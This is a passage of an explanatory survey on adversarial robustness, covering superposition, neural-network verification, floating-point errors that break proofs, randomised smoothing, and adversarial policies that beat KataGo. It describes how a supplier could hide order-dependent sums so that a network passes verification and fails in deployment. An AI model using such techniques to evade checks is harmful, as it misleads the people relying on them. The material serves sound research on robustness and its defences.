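A newer explanation concerns how a network stores features. A layer with $n$ neurons outputs $n$ numbers, which can be treated as a point in $n$-dimensional space. Many researchers think that networks represent each feature as a direction in this space. At most $n$ directions can all be at right angles to one another, but a network can store many more features if their directions overlap slightly. This is called *superposition*, and it works because most features are absent from most pictures.

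Suppose that feature $i$ has direction $v_i$, of length 1, and is present with strength $a_i$. When the network reads off feature $j$, it gets

$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It stays small on an ordinary picture because few features are present, but an attacker can change many features at once and choose the direction of each change. If a feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.1 each, shifting each of the others by 0.05 in the right direction changes its reading by 0.5. These small effects add up much as they do in Goodfellow's simple classifier.

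Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea on very small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. The networks stored more features when each feature was rarer, so the researchers could control the amount of superposition by changing how often features appeared. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, except for a dip in vulnerability when the networks arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training also reduced superposition.

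The researchers couldn't control superposition in a full-size network, so they examined ResNet18 image classifiers that other researchers had adversarially trained with different budgets. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that try to rebuild a layer's output from a few features chosen from a long list. More superposition should make the output harder to rebuild. The outputs of the more robust classifiers were easier to rebuild, which suggests that those classifiers had less superposition. The researchers couldn't think of another explanation, but the measure is indirect.

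Adversarial pictures also activated more of these features. In the last part of the network, ordinary pictures activated about 126 on average, and pictures altered by PGD activated 351. This fits an attack that works through many small overlaps. However, the one-step gradient attack raised the average only to 128 there, with somewhat larger increases earlier in the network. Gorton and Lewis attribute the difference to PGD being a stronger attack.

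They think superposition could also explain the relabelling experiment. In their view, an attack activates a mixture of useful features that happen to interfere with the target, and a new network can learn those features from the altered pictures. If so, superposition and useful patterns could both be part of the explanation for the 43.7%.

### Predicting attacks from overlaps

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) worked out which attack the overlaps should produce. Each input in their artificial task is a list of numbers giving the evidence for different classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The network compresses the list into a few numbers before it answers. Because the correct class is always known, the researchers could count an attack as successful only if it changed the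 network's answer without changing the correct one.

If $W$ is the table of weights that compresses the input, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions in which the network reads classes $j$ and $k$, a change $\delta$ to the input moves the score of class $k$ relative to class $j$ by

$$(w_k - w_j)^\top W\delta.$$

For a given total change, this is largest when $\delta$ points in the direction $W^\top(w_k - w_j)$. The changes PGD found closely matched this prediction, with a similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. This match is weaker evidence than it looks because the network is linear, so the predicted direction is also the gradient of the score difference, which PGD follows.

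Removing the compression was a better test. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, it represented the classes at right angles to one another, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

The team also used the task to explain transfer in more detail. When the pieces of evidence appeared independently, networks with different starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the team made neighbouring classes tend to appear together, all the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. Like Ilyas and colleagues, the team therefore attributes transfer to the data, but it argues that the data has this effect by shaping how networks arrange features internally.

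The team then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the final answer. When that layer used only two numbers to represent the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten numbers, the correlation fell to 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. Overlaps in that layer therefore can't explain much about those attacks, although features may still interfere in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but isn't necessary.

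### Robust networks with more superposition

If superposition were the main cause, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it doesn't. They also used sparse autoencoders, but estimated the number of features a layer uses. If feature $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of the total activity, the effective number of features is

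$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}.$$

Four equally active features give $F=4$, while one dominant feature and three weakly active ones give $F$ close to 1. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition.

In simple tasks with two classes, adversarial training increased the number of features, at most to about twice the original. With ten classes, it often reduced the number, by up to 60%. Larger networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the deepest layers had up to four times as many as before.

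These results may not directly contradict Gorton and Lewis's. Their classifiers had to learn ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and Bereska and colleagues found that hard tasks favour a reduction in features. The measurements also depend on the autoencoder, which can split one feature into several and inflate the count. Still, some networks became more robust while gaining features, which is strong evidence against a simple rule that more superposition means more vulnerability.

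Gorton and Lewis had already noticed that some of their small networks were more robust than expected from their superposition, and proposed that the arrangement of the overlaps matters as well as their number. This could reconcile the two studies, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because either a rise or a fall in superposition would fit the theory unless someone also measured the arrangement.

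Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to combine the superposition account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. In a small network like those of Gorton and Lewis, 30 features were strong and 70 were weak, and the weak ones represented non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features, even in settings where ordinary training kept all 100. The set-up makes this outcome likely, though, because the attacker could completely overwrite any weak feature. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attack's budget was a tenth of the size of a typical input, or roughly five to eight times the value of a weak feature.

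### What each explanation implies for repair

If adversarial examples were only bugs, building better networks, for instance ones that fit the training data less exactly, should get rid of them. That approach worked in Nakkiran's black-and-white task. But in real image classification, ordinary networks that make few mistakes on unaltered pictures still fail under attack, so removing ordinary mistakes is not enough. Penalizing large weights, a standard way to prevent overfitting, might even do harm. Stevinson and colleagues found that a stronger penalty made networks use fewer dimensions and made attacks follow the overlaps more closely. However, they measured the pattern of the attacks, and a clearer pattern doesn't by itself mean that more attacks succeed.

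If networks learn fragile patterns because the data contain them, *better data* should help. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by building training pictures that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses. They then trained a new network on these filtered pictures in the ordinary way. The last two columns of the table give robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two limits on the total change:

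| Training | Unaltered pictures | Limit 0.25 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, filtered pictures | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the data made the network far more robust, which shows that ordinary training does not always produce a fragile network. But adversarial training did much better, and the filtered pictures can't replace it because making them requires an adversarially trained network. Li and colleagues later used AutoAttack to test networks trained on such pictures, and found only limited robustness, with hardly any in networks that had learned without labels.

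The same explanation also supports *better training* as a repair, since adversarial training penalises a network for relying on patterns that an attacker can reverse. This repair is the best tested, and it works in part. It should reduce accuracy somewhat, because the network gives up useful information, and it should need more data to make up for the loss. Both predictions fit the results on RobustBench. But the loss of accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right, because Gorton and Lewis also expect it, on the grounds that a network with less superposition has room for fewer features.

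If superposition is the main cause, the fix is to change how the network represents features internally, either by giving each feature more room or by arranging the overlaps more safely. Giving every class its own direction stopped all the attacks in Stevinson's artificial task, which had only ten or a hundred classes and so needed only that many dimensions. An image network may store far more features than it has neurons, so separating them all could require a much larger network. Gorton and Lewis could not make that change in a real classifier, so they could not test whether it would make the classifier harder to fool.

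## Neural networks with proven robustness and the rounding errors that break the proofs

A network's robust accuracy may fall whenever someone designs a better attack. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proof that no input in a stated region makes the network give a forbidden answer. A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs.

### One property of a collision-avoidance system

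ACAS Xu is a system that advises drones how to avoid other aircraft. Its designers compressed a very large table of advice into 45 small neural networks. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns five scores, one for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and four for weak and strong turns to the left and right. ACAS Xu gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

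In 2017 Guy Katz and others used these networks to test an early verifier. One of the ten properties they checked concerns another aircraft that is straight ahead and flying towards the drone. The network must not answer "clear of conflict" if

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet,
- the other aircraft is within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and is flying almost directly towards the drone, and
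- the drone is flying at 980 feet per second or more and the other aircraft at 960 or more.

They proved this for all 42 networks on which they tested it. The proof covers every combination of the five numbers in the region, which contains far too many to try one by one.

The proof covers only that case, though, and doesn't apply to an aircraft 1,900 feet away. At those speeds, the two aircraft would meet in less than a second. A network that always advised turning the wrong way would also satisfy the property.

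For an image classifier, a verifier usually tries to prove that the correct label keeps the highest score for every permitted version of one picture. Each picture needs its own proof. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier finds a proof. If the proofs are right, no attack within the same budget can reduce the network's accuracy on the test pictures below this share.

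### Interval bounds

The simplest way to look for a proof is to work out the lowest and highest values each neuron could have, layer by layer. Most of these networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Consider a tiny network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1. Two neurons both compute $\text{ReLU}(x)$, and the output is the first minus the second:

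$$\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x).$$

If two neurons always have the same value, subtracting one from the other always gives 0. Interval arithmetic records only that each neuron is between 0 and 1, not that the two are equal, so it bounds the output between $0-1=-1$ and $1-0=1$.

The range from −1 to 1 contains the true answer, so the method is sound, meaning it never classifies something unsafe as safe. But it could not prove that the output stays below 0.5, even though this is true. In a real network, the same loss of precision happens at every layer, and the ranges can become too wide to be useful.

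### Linear bounds and splitting

A better method keeps each neuron's bounds as formulas in $x$. When $x$ is between 0 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(x) = x$, so the output is $x - x = 0$ and the bound is exact.

The problem is harder if $x$ can be anywhere from −1 to 1, because ReLU then bends at zero and no single straight line matches it. The verifier puts one line above the function and another below:

$$\alpha x \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(x) \;\le\; \frac{x+1}{2}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

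The output is therefore at most $\frac{x+1}{2} - \alpha x$. With $\alpha = 0$, this bound can be as high as 1, no better than the interval method. With $\alpha = \tfrac12$, the $x$ terms cancel, leaving a bound of $\tfrac12$. By the same reasoning, the output is at least $-\tfrac12$, so the range is half as wide as before. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, uses gradients to choose such slopes for whole networks.

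Splitting the problem into two cases removes the remaining error. If $x$ is negative or zero, both neurons are 0 and the output is $0-0=0$. If $x$ is positive, the output is $x-x=0$. The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete. This method is called *branch and bound*. The verifier computes bounds for the whole region, splits the region if the bounds are inconclusive, and tries again on each part until it has proved every part or found a counterexample.

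The amount of computation depends on the number of parts. Each neuron that might be on either side of its bend can double the number of cases, so $n$ such neurons can produce $2^n$ cases. If all 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network could be on either side, there would be about $10^{90}$. In practice, many neurons stay on one side throughout a small region, and good bounds settle most branches early. But no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

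In another threat model, an attacker may change only a few pixels, so a verifier has to cover every possible choice of pixels. A picture of 28 by 28 has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, so the verifier in *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) tries to prove many sets safe at once. If it can show that changing one particular pixel along with any four others is harmless, it can skip every set of five that contains that pixel. On fully connected networks it proved 87.2% of the candidate cases for five pixels, in 75 seconds on average, while the best earlier tool proved 42.5%.

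### The verification competitions of 2025 and 2026

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. Each case consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The figures for 2025 come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

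| Main track | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools ranked | 7 | 13 |
| Sets of cases | 16 | 24 |
| Cases settled by the winner, α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 3,164 |
| Of these, proofs | 1,493 | 1,982 |
| Of these, counterexamples | 1,082 | 1,182 |
| Wrong or unsupported answers, all tools | 62 or 495 | 1,135 |

The winner settled about 94% of the 3,373 cases in 2026. The main track had eight more sets of cases than in 2025, so the increase since then does not measure progress. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding sets designed for comparing one year with the next.

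The networks in 2026 ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million. The largest, the image classifier VGG-16, had been in the secondary track in 2025. In some of its 18 cases, the attacker may change only a single pixel, so its inclusion doesn't mean that verifiers can handle large networks in general. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. The α,β-CROWN team contributed two vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, but had to make them shallow and narrow, with only about 70,000 weights each, and the budget was just 1/255.

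The results of SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, roughly show how much splitting matters. It runs PGD to look for a counterexample, then tries linear bounds once, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SuperSimple because the designers of several sets had removed cases that simple linear bounds could prove.

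Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 cases without a wrong answer. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. An older verifier from the same university, nnenum, settled 1,378 cases and gave 58 wrong answers.

All but 180 of the 1,135 wrong or unsupported answers came from one new tool, Agate, which had a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. These counts may be too low, because nobody knows the right answer to most cases, and a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Two sets of cases address this problem, one with known counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding and the other with networks built from logic puzzles whose answers are known.

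The two figures for 2025 come from marking the same answers in two ways. The organisers found that some counterexamples violated the property on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently. They counted 62 wrong answers when they required an exact violation on their own machine. Allowing a tolerance of one millionth made more counterexamples valid, so many claimed proofs that contradicted them were counted as wrong, and the total rose to 495.

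In 2026 the organisers standardised the software that runs the network and required the input to satisfy the property's conditions exactly. A counterexample whose output misses by at most 0.0001 still earns full points, but it no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. This makes the scoring consistent, but it doesn't establish which answer is right on other computers.

### Training a network to be provable

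Verifiers do badly on networks trained with ordinary adversarial training. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) tested one such network on CIFAR-10 with the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. The network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 41.62%, but the verifier could not certify any of the first 500 test images, even with up to ten minutes for each. The verifier's bounds were too loose and there were too many cases to split, so this result doesn't show that the network fails on all 500 images.

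*Certified training* makes the bounds part of the training. Adversarial training uses the loss on a picture that PGD found, which is at most the true worst-case loss. Interval bounds give a number that is at least as large as the worst case. Recent methods combine the two, in the simplest version as

$$(1-w)\,\text{loss}_{\text{PGD}} + w\,\text{loss}_{\text{interval}},$$

where $w$ sets the balance. A larger $w$ generally makes the network easier to verify but less accurate, and if it is too large, certified accuracy falls as well.

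The crude interval bounds work better in training than tighter ones. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier work that attributes this to sudden jumps in the loss, which make training with tight bounds difficult. After training, a verifier uses tight bounds and splitting to search for the proofs.

De Palma and Melis's team each improved on this by training a new network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher". In De Palma's method, the new network learns internal features similar to the teacher's. In AD-CERT, the method from Melis's team, it learns to give an attacked picture the same probabilities that the teacher gives the original. At 8/255, AD-CERT has 36.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.84% certified accuracy, so its true robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point.

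Making a network provably robust lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures. AD-CERT labels only 53.69% of unaltered pictures correctly. De Palma's comparison isolates the loss better, because the teacher and student networks have the same design. Accuracy fell from 78.16% to 55.13% on unaltered pictures and from 41.62% to 36.80% under AutoAttack.

SortNet, an older method, does better at this budget, with a certified accuracy of 40.39% at 8/255, because its design prevents any score from changing by more than the largest change to any pixel value. If the correct label's score exceeds every other label's by more than $2\varepsilon$, no permitted change can overturn the result, and the proof needs no splitting. At 2/255, SortNet is well behind certified training, with 56.94% against AD-CERT's 65.08%.

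A verifier's time limit can leave it unclear which of two networks is more robust. The 2026 competition included an ordinary network and a wider one of similar design, both trained for a budget of 2/255. The ordinary network had 66.04% certified accuracy, and the verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds on another 6.58% of the pictures. The wider network had 60.28% certified accuracy with 14.33% undecided, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%, above the ordinary network's maximum of 72.62%. The verifier spent more than 16 days of computing on the wider network's undecided pictures alone.

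### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* avoids all calculations inside the network. It adds random noise to a picture many times, has the network label each noisy copy, and takes the majority label as its answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each pixel value. If the top label has probability at least $p$, and $p$ is above one half, no change shorter than

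$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the majority. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses this calculation.

The formula is easiest to derive when the boundary between two labels is flat and lies at distance $r$ from the picture. A noisy copy gets the other label only if the noise moves it more than $r$ towards the boundary, so the top label has probability $p = \Phi(r/\sigma)$. Solving for $r$ gives the formula. If an attacker moves the picture by less than $r$, it stays on the original side, so more than half of its noisy copies still get the original label. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and others proved that a flat boundary is the worst case, so the radius holds for boundaries of any shape.

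With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 2.33 and the certified radius is about 0.58. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, alters each value by about 2.7/255. The standard test lets an attacker change every value by up to 8/255, which allows a change three times as long, so this certificate doesn't cover it.

Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so it has to come from a sample. Suppose that all $n$ noisy copies get the same label. If the true probability were below $q$, the chance of this would be less than $q^n$. Setting $q^n = 0.001$ gives the highest $p$ that one can claim with 99.9% confidence:

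| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Highest $p$ one can claim | Radius for $\sigma = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 688 | 0.990 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |

Certifying a radius of 0.58 for one picture therefore takes at least 688 runs of the network, and more if any copy gets a different label. Going from 688 copies to 100,000 takes 145 times as much work but extends the radius by less than two-thirds. Even without a certificate, the system must run the network many times to find the majority label. At this level of confidence, up to one certificate in a thousand may be wrong. More noise would give a larger radius for the same $p$ but make the pictures harder to recognise.

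Smoothing works with a network of any size or design. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and others combined it with an image generator that removes the noise before classification. They certified about 79% of CIFAR-10 pictures for a radius of 0.25 and about 65% for 0.5. Changing each value by at most 2/255 moves a picture a distance of at most 0.44, so the 65% figure also applies to such changes.

| Method | Budget | Unaltered pictures | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
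|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained network on RobustBench | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | none reported |
| SortNet | 8/255 | 54.84% | – | 40.39% |
| AD-CERT | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Ordinary-width network in the 2026 competition | 2/255 | 83.54% | – | 66.04% |
| AD-CERT | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Smoothing with an image generator | 2/255 | – | – | about 65% (statistical) |

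At 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the table is little more than half of the best robust accuracy under attack. The need for proofs doesn't explain the whole gap, because the RobustBench network is also much larger than the certified ones and was trained on far more images.

### Pictures that violate a proof

These proofs usually treat the network as a formula with exact numbers, but a computer stores each number with limited digits and rounds after almost every calculation. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for pictures on which this rounding matters.

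They trained two small networks, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10, and used a verifier called MIPVerify. It is meant to be complete, which means that it should settle every case given enough time. Their search had three steps:

1. *Find a picture at the edge of a proof.* They darkened a test picture until the verifier still declared it robust, but would no longer do so if it were very slightly darker.
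2. *Find its weakest permitted version.* They used the verifier to find the altered picture on which the correct label's lead was smallest.
3. *Let rounding do the rest.* They made random changes of less than a millionth to that picture, stayed within the budget, and kept the changes that reduced the lead.

They tried this on 32 pictures from each dataset, with five ways of computing the networks' outputs on a processor or graphics chip. In 82 of the 320 combinations, they found a picture that the network mislabelled although the verifier had "proved" that none existed. All five failed on some pictures. Winograd convolution, a fast method that had the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

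The attacker in this experiment can choose both the starting picture and the change to it. Few ordinary photographs would be so close to the limit of what can be proved, so the 82 successes don't mean that a quarter of all certificates are false. But a certificate is supposed to hold for every input in its region, and an attacker will look for inputs near that limit.

CROWN, a less precise verifier that uses linear bounds without splitting, did better here. It proved 29 of the 32 original digit pictures robust but none of the darkened ones. Its bounds were loose enough to leave a margin at the edge. That margin doesn't protect against an attacker who also supplies the network. Jia and Rinard built a network whose decision depended on a difference of about one ten-millionth, and CROWN wrongly certified it. Further layers could enlarge the network's scores so that they looked normal.

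### Sums that depend on their order

Single precision, a common number format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits. It can store every whole number up to $2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$, but above that only every second one. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,217, which the format can't store, so the computer rounds it back to 16,777,216. The order of a sum therefore matters:

$$(16{,}777{,}216 + 1) - 16{,}777{,}216 = 0,$$
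$$(16{,}777{,}216 - 16{,}777{,}216) + 1 = 1.$$

In double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, both orders give 1.

A neuron adds up many weighted inputs in an order that depends on the software, the chip and even the number of pictures processed together. Graphics chips do many additions in parallel, so the order can also change from one run to the next. Because the order affects rounding, the same weights can produce slightly different networks on different computers.

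Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that this undermines even verifiers that account for their own rounding by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. For the sum above, in the first order, such a verifier gets a range from 0 to 2, which contains both possible answers. But suppose the sum is 512 ones, then 16,777,216, then −16,777,216. No rounding occurs in that order, so the verifier's range is just 512. If a computer instead starts with 16,777,216 and then adds the ones, each 1 is lost to rounding and the final result is 0. The verifier's range contains the exact answer but not the one this computer gives.

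The team hid sums like these in a digit classifier, so that an unexpected result would make it give wrong labels. A supplier could use this method to deliver a network that passes verification and misbehaves only on the customer's computer. One version had 0.11% accuracy when a graphics chip processed pictures one at a time in the software library PyTorch, and 98.11% when it processed them in groups of ten.

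The team ran eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on these networks. None detected the version that reacted to a different number format or the version with the 512 ones. All detected the easiest version, and DeepPoly, DeepZ and two tools built on them also detected a version of intermediate difficulty. The team attributes those successes to luck, because the methods don't guarantee them. None of the eight computing set-ups the team tried triggered the version with the 512 ones, so that result shows a gap in the proofs rather than a failure in use.

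Networks built without malicious intent are unlikely to contain such sums, and rounding usually changes their scores only slightly. But some counterexamples found in the 2025 competition worked on only some computers. A mathematically correct proof can still rest on a wrong model of the machine, as happened with CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor.

### Remedies and their cost

The easiest remedy is to leave a margin, for example by proving robustness to perturbations of up to 0.1 but claiming it only up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this because nobody has shown that the margin is large enough, and because a malicious developer can build a network that magnifies rounding errors as much as they like.

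A verifier could instead use exact fractions throughout, but that would probably be very slow. The proof would also hold only for a network that itself runs on exact fractions, and Jia and Rinard found no deep-learning library that supports this.

Including the deployed network's rounding in the bounds is more practical. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are reliable if the verifier uses the same number format, rounding rule and order of addition as the deployed network. The user then has to keep that order fixed. Changing the chip, the library or the number of images processed together could invalidate the proof, and the user might have to give up faster parallel calculations. Covering every possible order would remove this restriction, but the team suspects that the computation needed to find the worst order grows exponentially.

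Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to eventually write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them. This would catch many of the wrong answers in the competition. It would not detect that a correct proof was about the wrong version of the network, unless the proof also described the computer that runs the network.

Another approach is to change the network, restricting every weight and every neuron's output to multiples of a fixed step that is large compared with any possible rounding error. The computer can then round each sum to the nearest permitted value, which removes the error completely, so the order of addition makes no difference. The extreme version allows only the values 1 and −1, and verifiers for such binary networks can be both sound and complete.

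Binary networks are usually less accurate. The 2026 competition included three largely binary networks that recognise traffic signs. The only one with no ordinary numbers labelled 81.54% of German signs correctly. Another, with 2,368 ordinary numbers among its 1.8 million, reached 96.45%. Its larger input pictures may explain some of the difference, and its ordinary numbers make rounding errors possible again.

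## The weak adversary that beats a superhuman Go program

A verifier can check every permitted version of one picture, but the board game Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, too many to check, so people can only search for a player that beats a Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) report one that loses to amateurs but beats KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in almost every game. Its way of playing is called an *adversarial policy* because it was trained to make a particular opponent fail.

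### Groups, capture and rings

In Go, two players take turns either placing a stone of their colour, black or white, on a crossing of a 19-by-19 grid or passing. Stones of the same colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

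A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once. When two groups without eyes surround each other, the players race to fill each other's liberties.

In the main attack on KataGo, KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, while more of the attacker's stones close in from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside it, which have few liberties and no way out. Instead it plays elsewhere until the attacker fills the ring's last liberty and captures the ring, which decides the game.

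### Training against a frozen opponent

KataGo's neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. A search then tries promising moves and replies, using the network to judge the positions they lead to. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

KataGo learned by playing against itself, and its network was trained to predict the winner and the moves that its search favoured. Self-play can remove weaknesses because each side profits from the other's mistakes, and idealised forms of it provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In practice, a blind spot can survive if both sides share it, because neither learns to steer the game towards it.

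Wang and colleagues instead froze a copy of KataGo and trained a new network, the adversary, by having it play against that copy, a method they call *victim-play*. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a program in self-play assumes that its opponent plays as it does. Because the adversary started with random weights and would have lost every game to the full KataGo, the team began with an early, weaker version. They switched to a stronger version, or gave KataGo more search, each time the adversary won often enough.

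In this threat model, the attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but can't see its weights, so it can't compute gradients through the network. During a game, the adversary can only place stones or pass, like any other player.

### The passing attack

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It claimed one corner and left scattered stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. Under the scoring rules KataGo was using, an area with enemy stones in it earns no points. KataGo could have captured those stones, but it passed too early. The adversary then passed as well, ending the game and winning on points.

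The team fixed this with a rule that lets KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves are inside territory it can't lose. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games, and KataGo remained about as strong as before.

A rule was enough because the attack depended on one easily recognised action, a pass. The team then repeated the training against the patched KataGo and got a very different adversary, the one that uses rings. A rule against this *cyclic attack* would have to recognise dangerous rings and work out how to save them, which is what KataGo gets wrong.

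### More search, fewer losses

The cyclic adversary also beat the original KataGo without the passing rule. It used 600 visits per move, while KataGo used up to ten million:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, KataGo needs over an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two figures are imprecise because each comes from only 50 games, and the true rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

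In games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the adversary captured the ring.

The adversary took 2,223 GPU days to train (a GPU day is one day's work by a V100 graphics chip). Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of the computing used for KataGo, while a later estimate is 10%. The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to amateurs, so it is not simply a better player. As far as the team knows, no one had exploited either weakness before, although players had used KataGo since 2019.

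### A person learns the attack

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to any opponent.

The weakness also carried over to other Go programs, as adversarial examples do between image classifiers. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but its search was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of theirs. A player that loses to amateurs should also win almost no games against such programs. People did better with the same strategy, beating both programs as well as FineArt and Sai.

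David Wu, who created KataGo, also entered test positions into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo. In a 2023 comment on the forum post *Go has been un-solved*, he reported that all three badly misjudged rings, as KataGo did.

### Three defences

In December 2022 Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. Five months later, KataGo won 94.1% of its games against the original adversary even without search, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But after another 1,155 GPU days of training, the adversary won 47% of its games against this network searching with 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

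Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three kinds of defence more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was Wu's method of adding positions, which by then had been running for longer and affected a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's games.

The second was *repeated adversarial training*, which adapts the min-max training used on image classifiers to games. In each of nine rounds, the team trained KataGo until it reliably beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo. While KataGo was training, 18% of its games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play, which helped preserve its ordinary strength.

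For the third, the team built a new Go program around a *vision transformer*. Each layer of KataGo's convolutional network mostly combines information from neighbouring points, whereas a transformer can compare distant points directly. The new program reached roughly the level of top human players at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals.

Both kinds of adversarial training protected KataGo well against the original adversary, which also won only 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. All three defences failed against newly trained adversaries:

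| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Adversary's training, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| The same | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| The same | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| The same | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, final round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
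| The same | Cyclic, final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| The same | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last column includes the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from. The 467% is so high because the transformer had only 563 GPU days of training. Adapting the original adversary to it took about 409 more GPU days, or 73% of the compute used to train the transformer.

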